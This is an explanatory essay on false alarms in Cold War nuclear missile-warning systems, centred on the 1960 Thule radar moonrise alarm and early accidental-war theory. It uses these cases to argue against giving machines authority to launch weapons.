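# False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems and the case against letting machines launch

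## What does a missile warning system do, and what would it mean to let one launch weapons?

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles in flight and reports them to the people who must decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, when nuclear missiles could travel from one country to the other in about half an hour. Several times between 1960 and 1983, these systems reported attacks that were not happening. The causes included natural events, faulty parts, design errors and human mistakes. None of these false alarms led to a launch, but they became the standard evidence for requiring a person to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons after a system detects an attack.

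Of the two systems, the American one is much better documented, and it is still in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, cites an estimate that 250 separate systems, including those for missile warning, support the president's control of nuclear weapons from the ground, air and space. The Pentagon is now replacing many of them.

### From sensor to president

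*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, divides the warning system into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyze and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. There were four such posts. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command based in Colorado, decided whether North America was under attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. The other two were the Pentagon's command center and its underground substitute in Maryland.

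Suppose that in the early 1980s a missile leaves its silo in the Soviet Union. A satellite with infrared sensors detects the heat of its engines, which burn for several minutes. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space toward their targets. Radars in Greenland, Alaska or Britain can track them as they rise above the northern horizon. These radars make up the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which came into service from 1960. A computer at each sensor's ground station works out whether the object is a missile and where it is heading, an operator reviews the result, and a message goes to NORAD.

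*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis in operations research, describes the checks that follow. NORAD's staff call the station to ask whether its own screens show the same thing. They check the object against a catalog of more than 4,000 objects already in space, and ask about solar activity and any intelligence relevant to the launch. NORAD's commander then reports high or low confidence that the attack is real. Only the president can authorize firing a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

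Radar alone left little time for all this. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, put the minimum warning from BMEWS at close to 15 minutes, half the missile's flight time. Infrared satellites, the first of which went into operation in 1971, were expected to give perhaps 27 minutes. Submarines removed most of that warning time because they could fire from near the coast. The first radars for detecting their missiles gave three to seven minutes' notice.

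Marsh calculated how much of the missile's flight time would be left for the president. Her figures are in minutes after launch, except in the last two rows.

| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report complete | 2 | 2 |
| Computers label it a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
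| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| Minutes left for the president, if firing takes 3 | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Minutes left for the president, if firing takes 6 | 14 to 18 | 0 |

Encoding, sending, checking and carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes. Marsh thought six was more realistic, since the crews would be in shock. Her figures still look optimistic, because they allow NORAD's commander only half a minute to reach a judgment and include no time for finding the president or explaining the choices. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the warning, review the options and decide.

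A submarine attack may leave too little time to order a launch in response. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified records, published the findings of a 1981 Pentagon report. In one of the report's scenarios, American command posts and communications came under attack 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could get a launch order out in that time.

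### Why a detector cannot avoid both kinds of error

A warning system can fail by giving a false alarm, which is a warning of attack when there is none, or by missing a real attack.

Suppose a satellite gives every flash of heat a score from 0 to 100. Sunlight glinting off high clouds scores from 0 to 60, and burning missiles score from 50 to 100. Someone has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. If it is 61, no cloud sets off the alarm, but a missile that scores 55 goes unreported. If it is 50, the satellite catches every missile, but a bright cloud occasionally causes a false alarm. No setting in between avoids both errors, because the satellite can't tell a cloud that scores 55 from a missile that scores 55. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better sensor would shrink the overlap in scores.

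Hart and Goldwater found the same difficulty in the real satellites, which compared each flash with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave off similar patterns. The sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the system, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem." Error rates also varied widely between instruments. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, wrote that half of the initial reports from one radar network were false, while a satellite then in development might produce one false alarm a year. The National Security Archive has published his briefing paper.

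The threshold for a missile alarm depends on how people will respond to it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces. Under the rulebook, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero. Commanders whose troops are within reach of short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning, because a soldier who takes cover unnecessarily loses little. For an attack on North America, the rulebook requires "unambiguous" warning, because a president may act on it. Hayes thinks it may be delusional to count on that, since the information in a real crisis is usually poor.

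### Two kinds of sensor, three levels of conference

The main technical protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors relying on different physics should confirm a warning. An infrared satellite detects the heat of an engine and a radar detects a solid object, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other.

Marsh tried to quantify the gain from requiring confirmation. She assumed one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random. A second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first for a false attack by land-based missiles to look confirmed long enough to trigger a launch. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is 27 in 525,600, or about 0.00005, and the average wait is roughly 19,500 years. Marsh thought the true wait would be even longer, because the two alarms would also have to come from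 different types of sensor and show the missiles heading to the same place.

The calculation holds only if the two alarms are independent. A single fault in a computer that handles both sensors' reports could corrupt both, and the calculated odds would then not apply. The 1980 network only partly guarded against this. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites sent their data directly to all four command posts, but BMEWS reports reached SAC and the Pentagon only through NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore check what NORAD sent against data directly from the satellites, but not from the northern radars.

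Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. In Marsh's table, the radar confirms the launch three to seven minutes after the computers have labeled it a threat. If the missile comes from a submarine, that delay can use up all the time the president has to decide. Like a higher threshold, dual phenomenology therefore reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that confirmation of a real attack will come too late to act on.

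While the sensors gathered data, the officers at the command posts followed a fixed procedure for conferring. They first held a missile display conference, where the duty officers at the four posts compared their data. These conferences were routine, and NORAD counted thousands of them in 1979 and the first half of 1980. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect the forces. This happened four times in the same period. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Marsh wrote in 1985. The names have since changed, and the 2011 rulebook lists "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

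### Bombers can turn back

One way to protect the forces was to get the bombers ready for takeoff, or into the air. Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy and need several minutes to get clear, so SAC's commander could order them into the air on a warning. They would fly to holding positions and wait for an order to attack or go home. Wainstein and colleagues describe this as an option to launch on warning and recall, and note that missiles did not offer it. Warning could give crews time to bring a missile closer to firing, but they could not recall it once they had fired it.

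The Minuteman III, the current model, still carries no communication equipment and cannot be called back, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move*. The technology to stop a missile after launch does exist. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that a safety officer can blow up a test missile in flight by remote control, but missiles with nuclear warheads have no such device. The worry is that an enemy would get the destruct code and use it against a genuine retaliation. Frankel, a physicist, thought guessing the code was hopeless, because a code of 32 binary digits has about four billion possible values, and if the missile accepts only 100 tries, the chance of finding the right one is far below one in a million. To guard against theft, he suggested splitting the codes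 among several sites, but he conceded that no general principle could guarantee zero risk of espionage.

So a false alarm that sends up bombers wastes fuel and perhaps causes some anxiety in Moscow, but one that launches missiles starts a nuclear war. Before BMEWS was ready, National Security Council staff doubted that the United States could ever allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on information from a warning system alone. Two decades later, President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning still treated bombers differently. It required the forces to be ready to launch bombers on warning, but stated that the country did not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner."

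### From waiting for the explosion to launch by machine

Since missiles cannot come back, a government has to settle how much evidence it wants before they go, and who is to judge it.

The most cautious policy is to ride out an attack. The government retaliates only after enemy warheads have exploded, so that no launch rests on sensor data alone. It must accept losing whatever the first strike destroys, and it needs enough weapons that some will survive. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

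Launch on warning means firing on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. A person still gives the order. The American war plan gained this option in October 1979 under the name "launch under attack." The Joint Chiefs gave both terms the same definition, though Marsh uses "launch on warning" when only one type of sensor has reported an attack and "launch under attack" when two have. Supporters valued the option mainly as a deterrent, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough." A 1978 Pentagon study had already raised a different objection, that a president could decide within a few minutes but should not have to.

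A government could go further and reduce the human role to a check. Officials would write the launch rule beforehand. For example, missiles might launch if satellites and radar both report more than 200 warheads, unless a duty officer objects within two minutes. Marsh reports a related idea from the political scientist Paul Bracken, in which commanders hold emergency authority in advance, with instructions to use their weapons if signs of an attack appear. The duty officer's check seems worth little unless the officer knows something the rule doesn't already account for.

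Under machine launch authority, the most automated arrangement, a computer's finding that an attack is under way is enough to fire the weapons. Bereanu, whose work Marsh reviews, modeled two such systems facing each other. The American system launches on a false alarm, Soviet sensors detect the real missiles, and the Soviet system launches in response, all without a human decision. Marsh answered that in the actual American system, one set of computers handled warning and a completely different set controlled launches, with people judging the data at every step. In 1983, however, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences publicly threatened "automatic" retaliation.

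Launch on warning and machine launch authority depend on the same sensors, so an argument against letting a machine launch may also count against launch on warning. That depends on what the false alarms show. If they show that the data are untrustworthy, the argument applies to both, because a president with ten minutes and the same data is in much the same position as the computer. But if they show that people notice errors that machines pass on, then the president's order is a safeguard, and the argument applies only to machine launch.

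War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the option to launch before the warheads land makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the alarm is false, because the United States will retaliate against a real attack anyway. This holds whether a person or a machine gives the order. Defenders of the option reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president can wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. A programmer could tell a machine to wait too, but someone would have to define in advance what counts as ambiguous, while the defenders are relying on a person to recognize it at the time. Whether the alarms of 1960 to 1983 support their view depends on what failed in each case and how anyone found out.

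## What happened on 5 October 1960, and how did the story grow?

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in northwest Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and NORAD received them as a warning of missile attack. In the version most people now hear, a thousand missiles appear on the screens and a Canadian officer prevents a war by asking where the Soviet leader is. The official histories are much less dramatic and contradict parts of that story.

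### A radar in its first week

Thule was the first BMEWS station. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Defense Command, dates the station's entry into limited service to 1 October, four days before the alarm. The contractor, RCA, ran the station with about 700 people, who still had to finish calibrating and testing the equipment. The Air Force did not declare the station ready for manual operation until 31 December, or for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

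Thule also lacked the tracking radars its designers had planned. Fixed search radars, each with a reflector 400 feet wide, were meant to spot objects, and three steerable tracking radars were meant to follow them. One purpose of the tracking radars was to reduce false alarms. The Pentagon then capped spending, and Thule opened with four search radars and no tracking radar to check their detections. Construction of a single tracking radar began in October 1960, and its tests ran until December 1961.

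### Why the moon looked close

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves, which travel at about 300,000 kilometers a second, and times their echoes. Ray gives the search radar's range as 2,500 nautical miles, or 4,630 kilometers, and an echo from that distance takes 0.031 seconds to return. ArmsNet, a reference site on military equipment, lists the radar's rate as 27 pulses a second, or one every 0.037 seconds, which is long enough for a pulse to reach an object about 3,000 nautical miles away and return. That distance fits the maximum range in Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), a magazine article published two months before the alarm. The echo from any missile in range therefore returned before the next pulse left, so the equipment could match each echo to the latest pulse.

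The moon's echo took about 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a 1962 profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had managed the project. By then the radar had sent 70 more pulses. If the equipment timed the echo from the last of them, the sum looks like this:

- Apparent delay: 2.6 − (70 ÷ 27) = 0.0074 seconds
- Apparent distance: 0.0074 × 300,000 ÷ 2 = about 1,100 kilometers

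The result depends heavily on rounding. Time also gives the moon's distance as 240,000 miles, and the same method then puts the apparent object about 3,200 kilometers away. Whatever the true distance, the apparent distance always falls between zero and 5,550 kilometers, the range in which the radar was used to detect missiles.

Thule's radar could detect the moon, despite its distance, because the moon is more than 2,000 miles wide and the radar's transmitters were extremely powerful. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the moon's distance returns a signal about 50 million times fainter than the same object at the edge of the radar's range. ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), a paper from the Pentagon's research office, says that only a few years earlier engineers had thought any radar echo from the moon remarkable. By April 1961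 these echoes were so common and strong that the office called them a nuisance.

The radar's beams swept from side to side every few seconds, so each sweep across the moon would have produced new echoes. That may be why the moon was mistaken for many missiles, although neither official history gives a number.

### The alarm had no targets

Each search radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile would cross the lower fan and, seconds later, the upper one. The radar measured its position and velocity at each crossing, and from these the computer could work out where the missile had come from and where it would land. Ray reports that when the moon crossed the fans, 20 minutes passed between the lower fan's alarm and the upper fan's. This is presumably why the computer could not fit a missile's path to the echoes.

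The warning nevertheless reached alarm level five, the highest then in use. NORAD's display was designed to show the areas under threat and the minutes left before the next impact, but this time the computer predicted none. According to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the warning as false for that reason. Wainstein and colleagues also report no predicted impact points, and add that SAC treated the alarm as false too. They mention echoes in only one fan, which would be consistent with the officers dismissing the warning before the moon reached the second.

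These two accounts are the best evidence available, but they may not be independent, since both are studies for the military and may rest on the same command records. Neither describes what the officers said to each other or how frightened they were. The official version may sound calm partly because a staff historian wrote it years later.

### The story breaks in London

The public first heard of the alarm seven weeks later, when the story appeared in London on 24 November, and SAC confirmed it almost two weeks after that, according to National Guardian (1960), a left-wing New York weekly. The paper's account, from 19 December, already has much of the drama. In it, computers interpret the echoes as a "mass attack," a red telephone rings at SAC, and 1,500 bombers around the world stand by. SAC asks Thule for confirmation and gets no answer, because an iceberg has cut the undersea cable. Thule's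 officers need half an hour to find a radio and send the all clear. The paper is inconsistent about the delay, which it also gives as "more than five minutes."

A cut cable is plausible because Thule's main link to Colorado ran through a cable to Newfoundland, and the second main route, by radio, did not open until September 1961. Ray mentions broken cables, but blames fishing trawlers and does not connect the breaks with the moonrise. If the report from the upper fan reached NORAD when the moon crossed that fan, some connection was still working 20 minutes into the alarm. The claim that an iceberg cut the cable has a source from the time, but the official histories do not support it.

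It is harder to tell whether the bombers were alerted. Time's profile also describes them as "poised on the runways," and a brief standby order would be consistent with the statement that SAC treated the alarm as false. Two members of Parliament asked the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, whether the Americans had alerted the bombers based in Britain (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 29 November 1960). When another member, Konni Zilliacus, pressed the point, Macmillan said that no British forces, and no American forces in Britain, had been alerted (Hansard, 15 December 1960). If he was right, the alert was not worldwide, but his answer does not cover bases elsewhere.

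Zilliacus warned that such an alarm could plunge Britain into war "by complete accident." This was an early use of the moonrise in the argument over accidental war, which soon became the subject of studies. According to the National Guardian, the Daily Mail had asked American officers whether they would fire on a single radar report. One replied that if all the sources confirmed an attack, rockets might be launched before any bombs fell on America, which is launch on warning. His condition assumed several sources, but in October 1960 there was only one BMEWS station, with one kind of radar.

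### Where was Khrushchev?

By the following spring, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, had become the hero of the story. In Hansard for 8 March 1961, Fenner Brockway, a member of Parliament, referred to a recent "disclosure" about the alarm and called it very fortunate that Slemon had been there. He may have meant John Hubbell's article in *Reader's Digest*, which came out that spring and which later writers often cite.

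The question about Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in print by November 1961, when Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, carried an essay by Roger Hagan against civil defense. In Hagan's telling, Slemon asks an officer where Khrushchev is and hears that he is in New York City, which makes a Soviet attack at that moment seem inconceivable. Hagan used the anecdote to argue that a country that builds shelters makes false alarms more dangerous to itself, because the same radar data would have looked more like an attack if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter.

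Khrushchev was in New York that week, so the exchange could easily have happened. This Day in the 60s (2006), a blog that retells the news of the decade, places him at the United Nations on 1 October, the day Thule began round-the-clock operation. But Hagan names no source for the exchange, and neither official history mentions Slemon or Khrushchev.

A CBS drama broadcast during Kennedy's presidency gave a different version of the story. As Time described it, officers consider using the hot line to advise Washington to retaliate. They then notice that the computers show no launch point and no impact points, and the NORAD commander decides that it is not an attack. The drama matches the declassified histories on the main technical point.

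Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star report on a later communications failure, instead cites the moonrise as proof that the safeguards work. In his version, the radar reported a single missile and SAC "stopped well short of an accidental war." Nine days later, on 10 April 1962, a question in Hansard cited both incidents as reasons to stop the Americans from alerting their British bases on their own authority.

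### A thousand missiles

The later versions add checkable details, several of which are wrong. *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a chronology by the Danish peace group Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a 1973 book by Marc Ian Barasch in which aircraft scramble, crews fuel missiles and fingers rest on buttons. Barasch calls the radar "White Alice," but that was the name of a communications network in Alaska.

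Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* has the fullest popular account. In it, Slemon doubts the warning partly because the stations in Alaska and England cannot confirm it, but Alaska's did not open until September 1961 and England's until September 1963. The account also places the scene inside Cheyenne Mountain, whereas NORAD was then working in a three-story, windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. It gives Slemon authority to order a retaliatory strike, although NORAD's job was to assess an attack and SAC controlled the bombers. In the television drama, the officers had thought only of advising Washington.

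The number of missiles has changed just as freely.

| Account | What the radar reported | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| National Guardian, 1960 | A "mass attack" | A message from Thule |
| CBS drama, described by Time | More than 100 objects | No launch or impact points |
| Fryklund, 1962 | One missile | Not explained |
| Time's profile, 1962 | Strong reflections | Holmes recognizes the moon from a description by telephone |
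| Barasch, 1973 | A swarm | Someone works it out after 20 minutes |
| Wainstein and colleagues | Moon echoes in one fan | No impact points |
| Today I Found Out | Nearly 1,000 missiles | Khrushchev is in New York |

Commonplace Facts (2025) repeats the figure of nearly a thousand missiles and says the alarm sounded within minutes of the system being switched on. That figure was implausibly high for 1960. The planners who ordered BMEWS had expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch about 100 missiles by that year, and Today I Found Out itself says American intelligence knew of only four.

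Accounts also disagree about the time of the alarm. Time magazine reported that Holmes was roused from bed in New Jersey, while Barasch puts the alarm in the afternoon. The moon was about a day past full, so it rose over Greenland near sunset, when it was afternoon in Colorado and early evening in New Jersey. Barasch therefore seems to have been right about the time, despite getting the radar's name wrong.

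The most quoted detail, that the warning had a certainty of 99.9 percent, is also the hardest to trace. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the figure without a source, and it appears in neither official history. It may be someone's translation of alarm level five, which Today I Found Out takes to mean near certainty. But a top alarm level is not necessarily a probability, and there was little basis for 99.9 percent when the computer could not predict where even one missile would land. Wright does acknowledge that the accounts disagree about whether the officers were calm or close to panic.

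### The repair, and what the designers had missed

Ray says that engineers devised a permanent fix that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Wainstein and colleagues call it "improved gating," a way to filter out unwanted signals. Timing alone could not have separated the two kinds of echo, because one from the moon can arrive at the same instant as one from a missile. Newsy's *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* gives an explanation that would work, which is that the radar changed frequency before a pulse could reach the moon and return, so the receiver was tuned to a different frequency when the echo arrived. The change would have to come more than 0.03 seconds after the pulse, to let missile echoes in, and less than 2.6 seconds after it.

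Another possible method is to calculate where the moon will be and ignore echoes from that direction. This is simpler, but the radar would also miss any missile in the same part of the sky. It is unclear from the official histories how far the engineers relied on either method.

The usual lesson is that the designers never thought of the moon. Wright draws this lesson, and in the 1980s computer scientists such as Brian Cantwell Smith and Alan Borning used the incident to argue about the limits of software. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* takes its title from the incident. The record mostly supports this reading. In November 1957 the Air Force required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, so its planners had considered some natural causes, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not include the moon. However, the planners knew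 that the system lacked a tracking radar and accepted this to save money, and the alarm came during a period set aside for finding faults.

Test equipment and vehicles driving near the reflectors later caused more false reports, so the staff moved the test equipment into screened rooms and fitted suppression kits to the vehicles. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

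A computer programmed to launch at alarm level five would have launched on 5 October 1960. A programmer could have prevented that by also requiring a predicted impact point, or a crossing of both fans within seconds. According to the official histories, the officers at NORAD did little more than apply such a check by hand. But somebody has to think of the right check beforehand. A rule that only required alarms from both fans would have failed within months, when the satellites set off alarms in both.

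In the popular version, Slemon judges an attack implausible because of a fact from outside the warning system, Khrushchev's whereabouts. No such rule would have covered that. This is a much better argument for leaving the decision to a person, but the evidence that it happened is much weaker than the evidence for the missing impact points.

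## What did the first studies of accidental war say about false alarms?

The argument that a false alarm could start a nuclear war predates the moonrise alarm at Thule, and was first made about bombers rather than missiles. People called the danger accidental war, usually meaning a war that no government decided on, started by a technical fault, a misread signal or an unauthorized act. Soviet leaders had rarely used the term before late 1957, according to *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a study by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign radio. Khrushchev began discussing the danger that November, after an American general announced that bombers carrying hydrogen bombs were always in the air. At first he worried mainly that a pilot might misunderstand an order or have a breakdown. In April 1958 the Soviet government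 raised the danger of misread radar signals.

### A complaint about meteors

On 18 April 1958, the Soviet Union asked for an urgent meeting of the United Nations Security Council about American bomber flights toward its borders. In a statement that the United Nations circulated, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited the American news agency United Press. He said that bombers carrying nuclear weapons set off across the Arctic whenever American radar operators mistook blurred shapes caused by meteor showers or electronic interference for missiles.

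Gromyko saw two dangers in this. American generals might one day fail to realize in time that a meteor was not a missile, and let the bombers fly on. The Soviet air force might also adopt the same practice, since meteors appear on Soviet radar too. Each side's radar would then show real bombers approaching, sent up on a false alarm.

The Americans replied that no such flights had taken place. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, summarized the reply in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He called the United Press report inaccurate and said that bombers had flown such routes only in planned exercises and would not fly them in response to a type of warning that was so often false. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gave a narrower denial. In its account, unidentified shapes on the radar did lead to alerts, and crews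 did take off toward their targets, but in an emergency of this kind they had never reached the point where they would have to turn back. If Time was right, the Soviet charge was exaggerated but had some basis in fact.

President Eisenhower was unhappy that the Pentagon had apparently approved the press releases behind the story, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. He also had some sympathy with the fear. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on an earlier Soviet protest that year records that his military advisers had stressed the need to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States. Eisenhower thought the Soviets might think the same way and misread an American overflight as the start of a war.

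The complaint achieved little at the United Nations. The United States proposed international inspection of the Arctic instead, and on 2 May the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal, which the other ten members of the Security Council supported. The Soviet campaign was aimed mostly at foreigners. In the two weeks after Gromyko's protest, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service counted 249 Soviet broadcasts about the flights, only 15 of them for Soviet listeners. Even so, Wohlstetter thought it would be "a great mistake" to dismiss the charges as propaganda.

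### What fail-safe could and could not do

The American case rested on a procedure called fail-safe. The Air Force's chief of staff described it to his colleagues early in 1958, in the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Before takeoff, each crew learned a point on its route that it must not pass without a further order. If the crew had not received the "go" word before it reached that point, it flew home. From 1 March, SAC's commander had instructions to launch his alert bombers automatically under this procedure in an emergency.

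Under the alternative that Wohlstetter described, crews would continue to their targets unless someone recalled them, so a bomber whose radio failed might miss the recall and start a war by itself. Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the message. The chance that at least one flies on is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Over ten such alarms, it rises to about 63 percent. Wohlstetter wrote, without giving figures, that with repeated false alarms the probability of war would approach certainty.

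Under fail-safe, a crew with a broken radio goes home. This weakens retaliation, because some bombers will turn back in a real war. In the Air Force's tests the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft, so about one in twenty would have turned back by mistake. That is a small loss compared with the danger of a lost message leading to an attack by mistake, which fail-safe removes.

The fail-safe procedure did less about Gromyko's second danger, because a Soviet radar operator who saw bombers coming had no way to know their orders. The chief of staff wrote that a fail-safe launch carried not "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, but that is true only if the other side does nothing. Wohlstetter more carefully argued that fail-safe made miscalculation somewhat less likely, though still possible, by giving governments more time before they had to commit themselves.

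It also did not work for missiles, which nobody could recall. The chief of staff expected the coming missile-warning radars to report false targets, and he did not want to launch missiles in response to their warnings. So the Air Force had foreseen this kind of error more than two years before Thule's radar detected the moon.

### Forces that can afford to wait

Wohlstetter's main subject was surprise attack, which led him to write about accidents. He argued that two countries with nuclear weapons would not deter each other if either could destroy the other's weapons on the ground, though most people assumed that deterrence was automatic. Each country could then hope to survive only by striking first, like a gunfighter in a Western.

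However, the measures that protected against surprise attack also made accidents more likely. Keeping weapons on alert, spreading them out and moving them around creates more opportunities for a fault or an unauthorized act, and leaves people less time to think. Wohlstetter feared mechanical failures, disturbed individuals, hurried decisions and governments that misread ambiguous signals, as well as the pressure to strike first. He proposed protecting forces in the ways that added least to the risk of accident, and took fail-safe as his model.

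He also wanted some protection for cities in case all this failed. An attack that began by accident might be badly organized, and he thought defenses could then raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million.

By 1960, accidental war was a subject in its own right. John Phelps and colleagues at Ohio State University wrote a report on it, *Accidental war: some dangers in the 1960's*, known as the Mershon report. That September, a month before the moonrise false alarm, the economist Thomas Schelling published the essay that explains most clearly how a false alarm could lead to war.

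### Schelling: accidents do not cause wars

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had explained accidental war in more detail than analysts had. It was easy to imagine a seagull or a meteor on a radar screen, but harder to explain how that would lead to war. He argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can only prompt somebody to decide, so governments have to change what that person stands to gain or lose as well as prevent accidents.

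The risk of accidental war starts with the advantage of striking first. A false alarm is harmless if a country can wait an hour for better evidence without losing anything. But if waiting might mean losing most of its weapons, the country is under great pressure to act before it knows whether the alarm is real. Its enemy is under the same pressure, and both sides know it, so each may consider attacking because it expects the other to attack out of fear.

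Schelling gives no figures, but a made-up case shows how this works. North and South both have nuclear missiles, and neither wants a war. North's radar reports an attack, and its officers think there is a 20 percent chance that the report is true. North's losses are scored from 0, for no war, to 100. If North fires at once, it destroys some of South's missiles, and its loss from South's remaining missiles is 60. For simplicity, we assume that loss is the same whether the alarm is true or false. If North waits and South attacks, North loses most of its missiles on the ground and suffers the full 100.

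Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, against 60 for firing, so North waits. But it gets its missiles ready as a precaution, and South notices. North's officers now think that even if the alarm is false, there is a 60 percent chance that South will attack because it fears North is about to. The total chance of an attack is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68. Waiting now has an expected loss of 68, against 60 for firing, so North fires, even though the radar evidence has not changed and its officers still think the original alarm was probably false.

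In general, firing looks better than waiting once the chance of attack exceeds the loss from firing divided by the loss from being hit first. Protecting the missiles, for example by burying them or putting them in submarines, raises that threshold.

| | Loss if North fires first | Loss if North is hit first | Chance of attack at which firing looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' missiles exposed | 60 | 100 | 60% |
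| North's missiles protected | 60 | 75 | 80% |
| Both sides' missiles protected | 70 | 75 | 93% |

With its missiles protected, North waits even when it puts the chance of an attack by South at 68 percent. South can work this out, so it has less reason to strike out of fear. If the chance of such a strike falls from 60 to 10 percent, the total chance of an attack falls from 68 to 28 percent. Schelling called this "double security", meaning that a country's ability to wait reduces its enemy's fear as well as its own.

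The sum includes only North's losses, not the people North would kill in South or the horror of having started a war by mistake. A leader who cared about those would need much stronger evidence. Frightened people would also have to guess the probabilities in minutes.

Schelling feared the pressure to strike first, and his preferred remedy was forces that could survive an attack. He saw better warning partly as competing with those forces for money. A country that relies on warning has to decide what to do when it gets one, and either choice may be disastrous. He also noted that a fifteen-minute response is no use if the leader proves "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer."

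Launch on warning puts a president under the pressure Schelling described, and having a person in charge does not remove it. But Schelling's claim that only decisions cause wars assumes that somebody decides after the alarm. If a machine has the authority to launch, officials made the decision when they approved its rule, and an accident can cause the war. The other side would also have to worry about every false alarm in that system, because nobody could choose to wait.

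Herman Kahn, who had also worked at RAND, listed false alarms among the ways war might begin inadvertently, along with mechanical error, human error and unauthorized behavior. He listed separately the "self-fulfilling prophecy," a spiral in which two frightened countries take precautions that seem to confirm each other's fears. The distinction is useful because a false alarm can start the spiral, but so can a real military exercise. Like Wohlstetter, Kahn favored civil defense in case deterrence failed.

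### Would fewer weapons help?

Many people who worried about accidental war wanted disarmament because they thought more weapons would mean more accidents. Goldstein and Miller made this case against the deterrence theorists in *Accidental War* (1962). They thought the probability of accidental war would multiply as arsenals grew, though they said nobody could quantify it. They worried less about defective weapons than about "the probable fallibility of human judgment," and doubted that any control system could anticipate every way people might behave.

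Schelling had already disputed the link between the number of weapons and the risk of accidental war. A small force that an enemy could destroy in one blow might make both sides more nervous than a large one that could survive. The reliable communications and careful command procedures needed for safety are also expensive. A practice can even cause more accidents and still make accidental war less likely. Schelling's example was keeping bombers in the air, which might lead to more crashes but would protect part of the force from a surprise attack, so the government would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

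The two arguments are partly about different situations. Schelling's is strongest when a government is deciding how to respond to an ambiguous signal. It is weaker for an unauthorized act by a crew, because more weapons create more opportunities for such an act and the government may have no decision to make until afterward.

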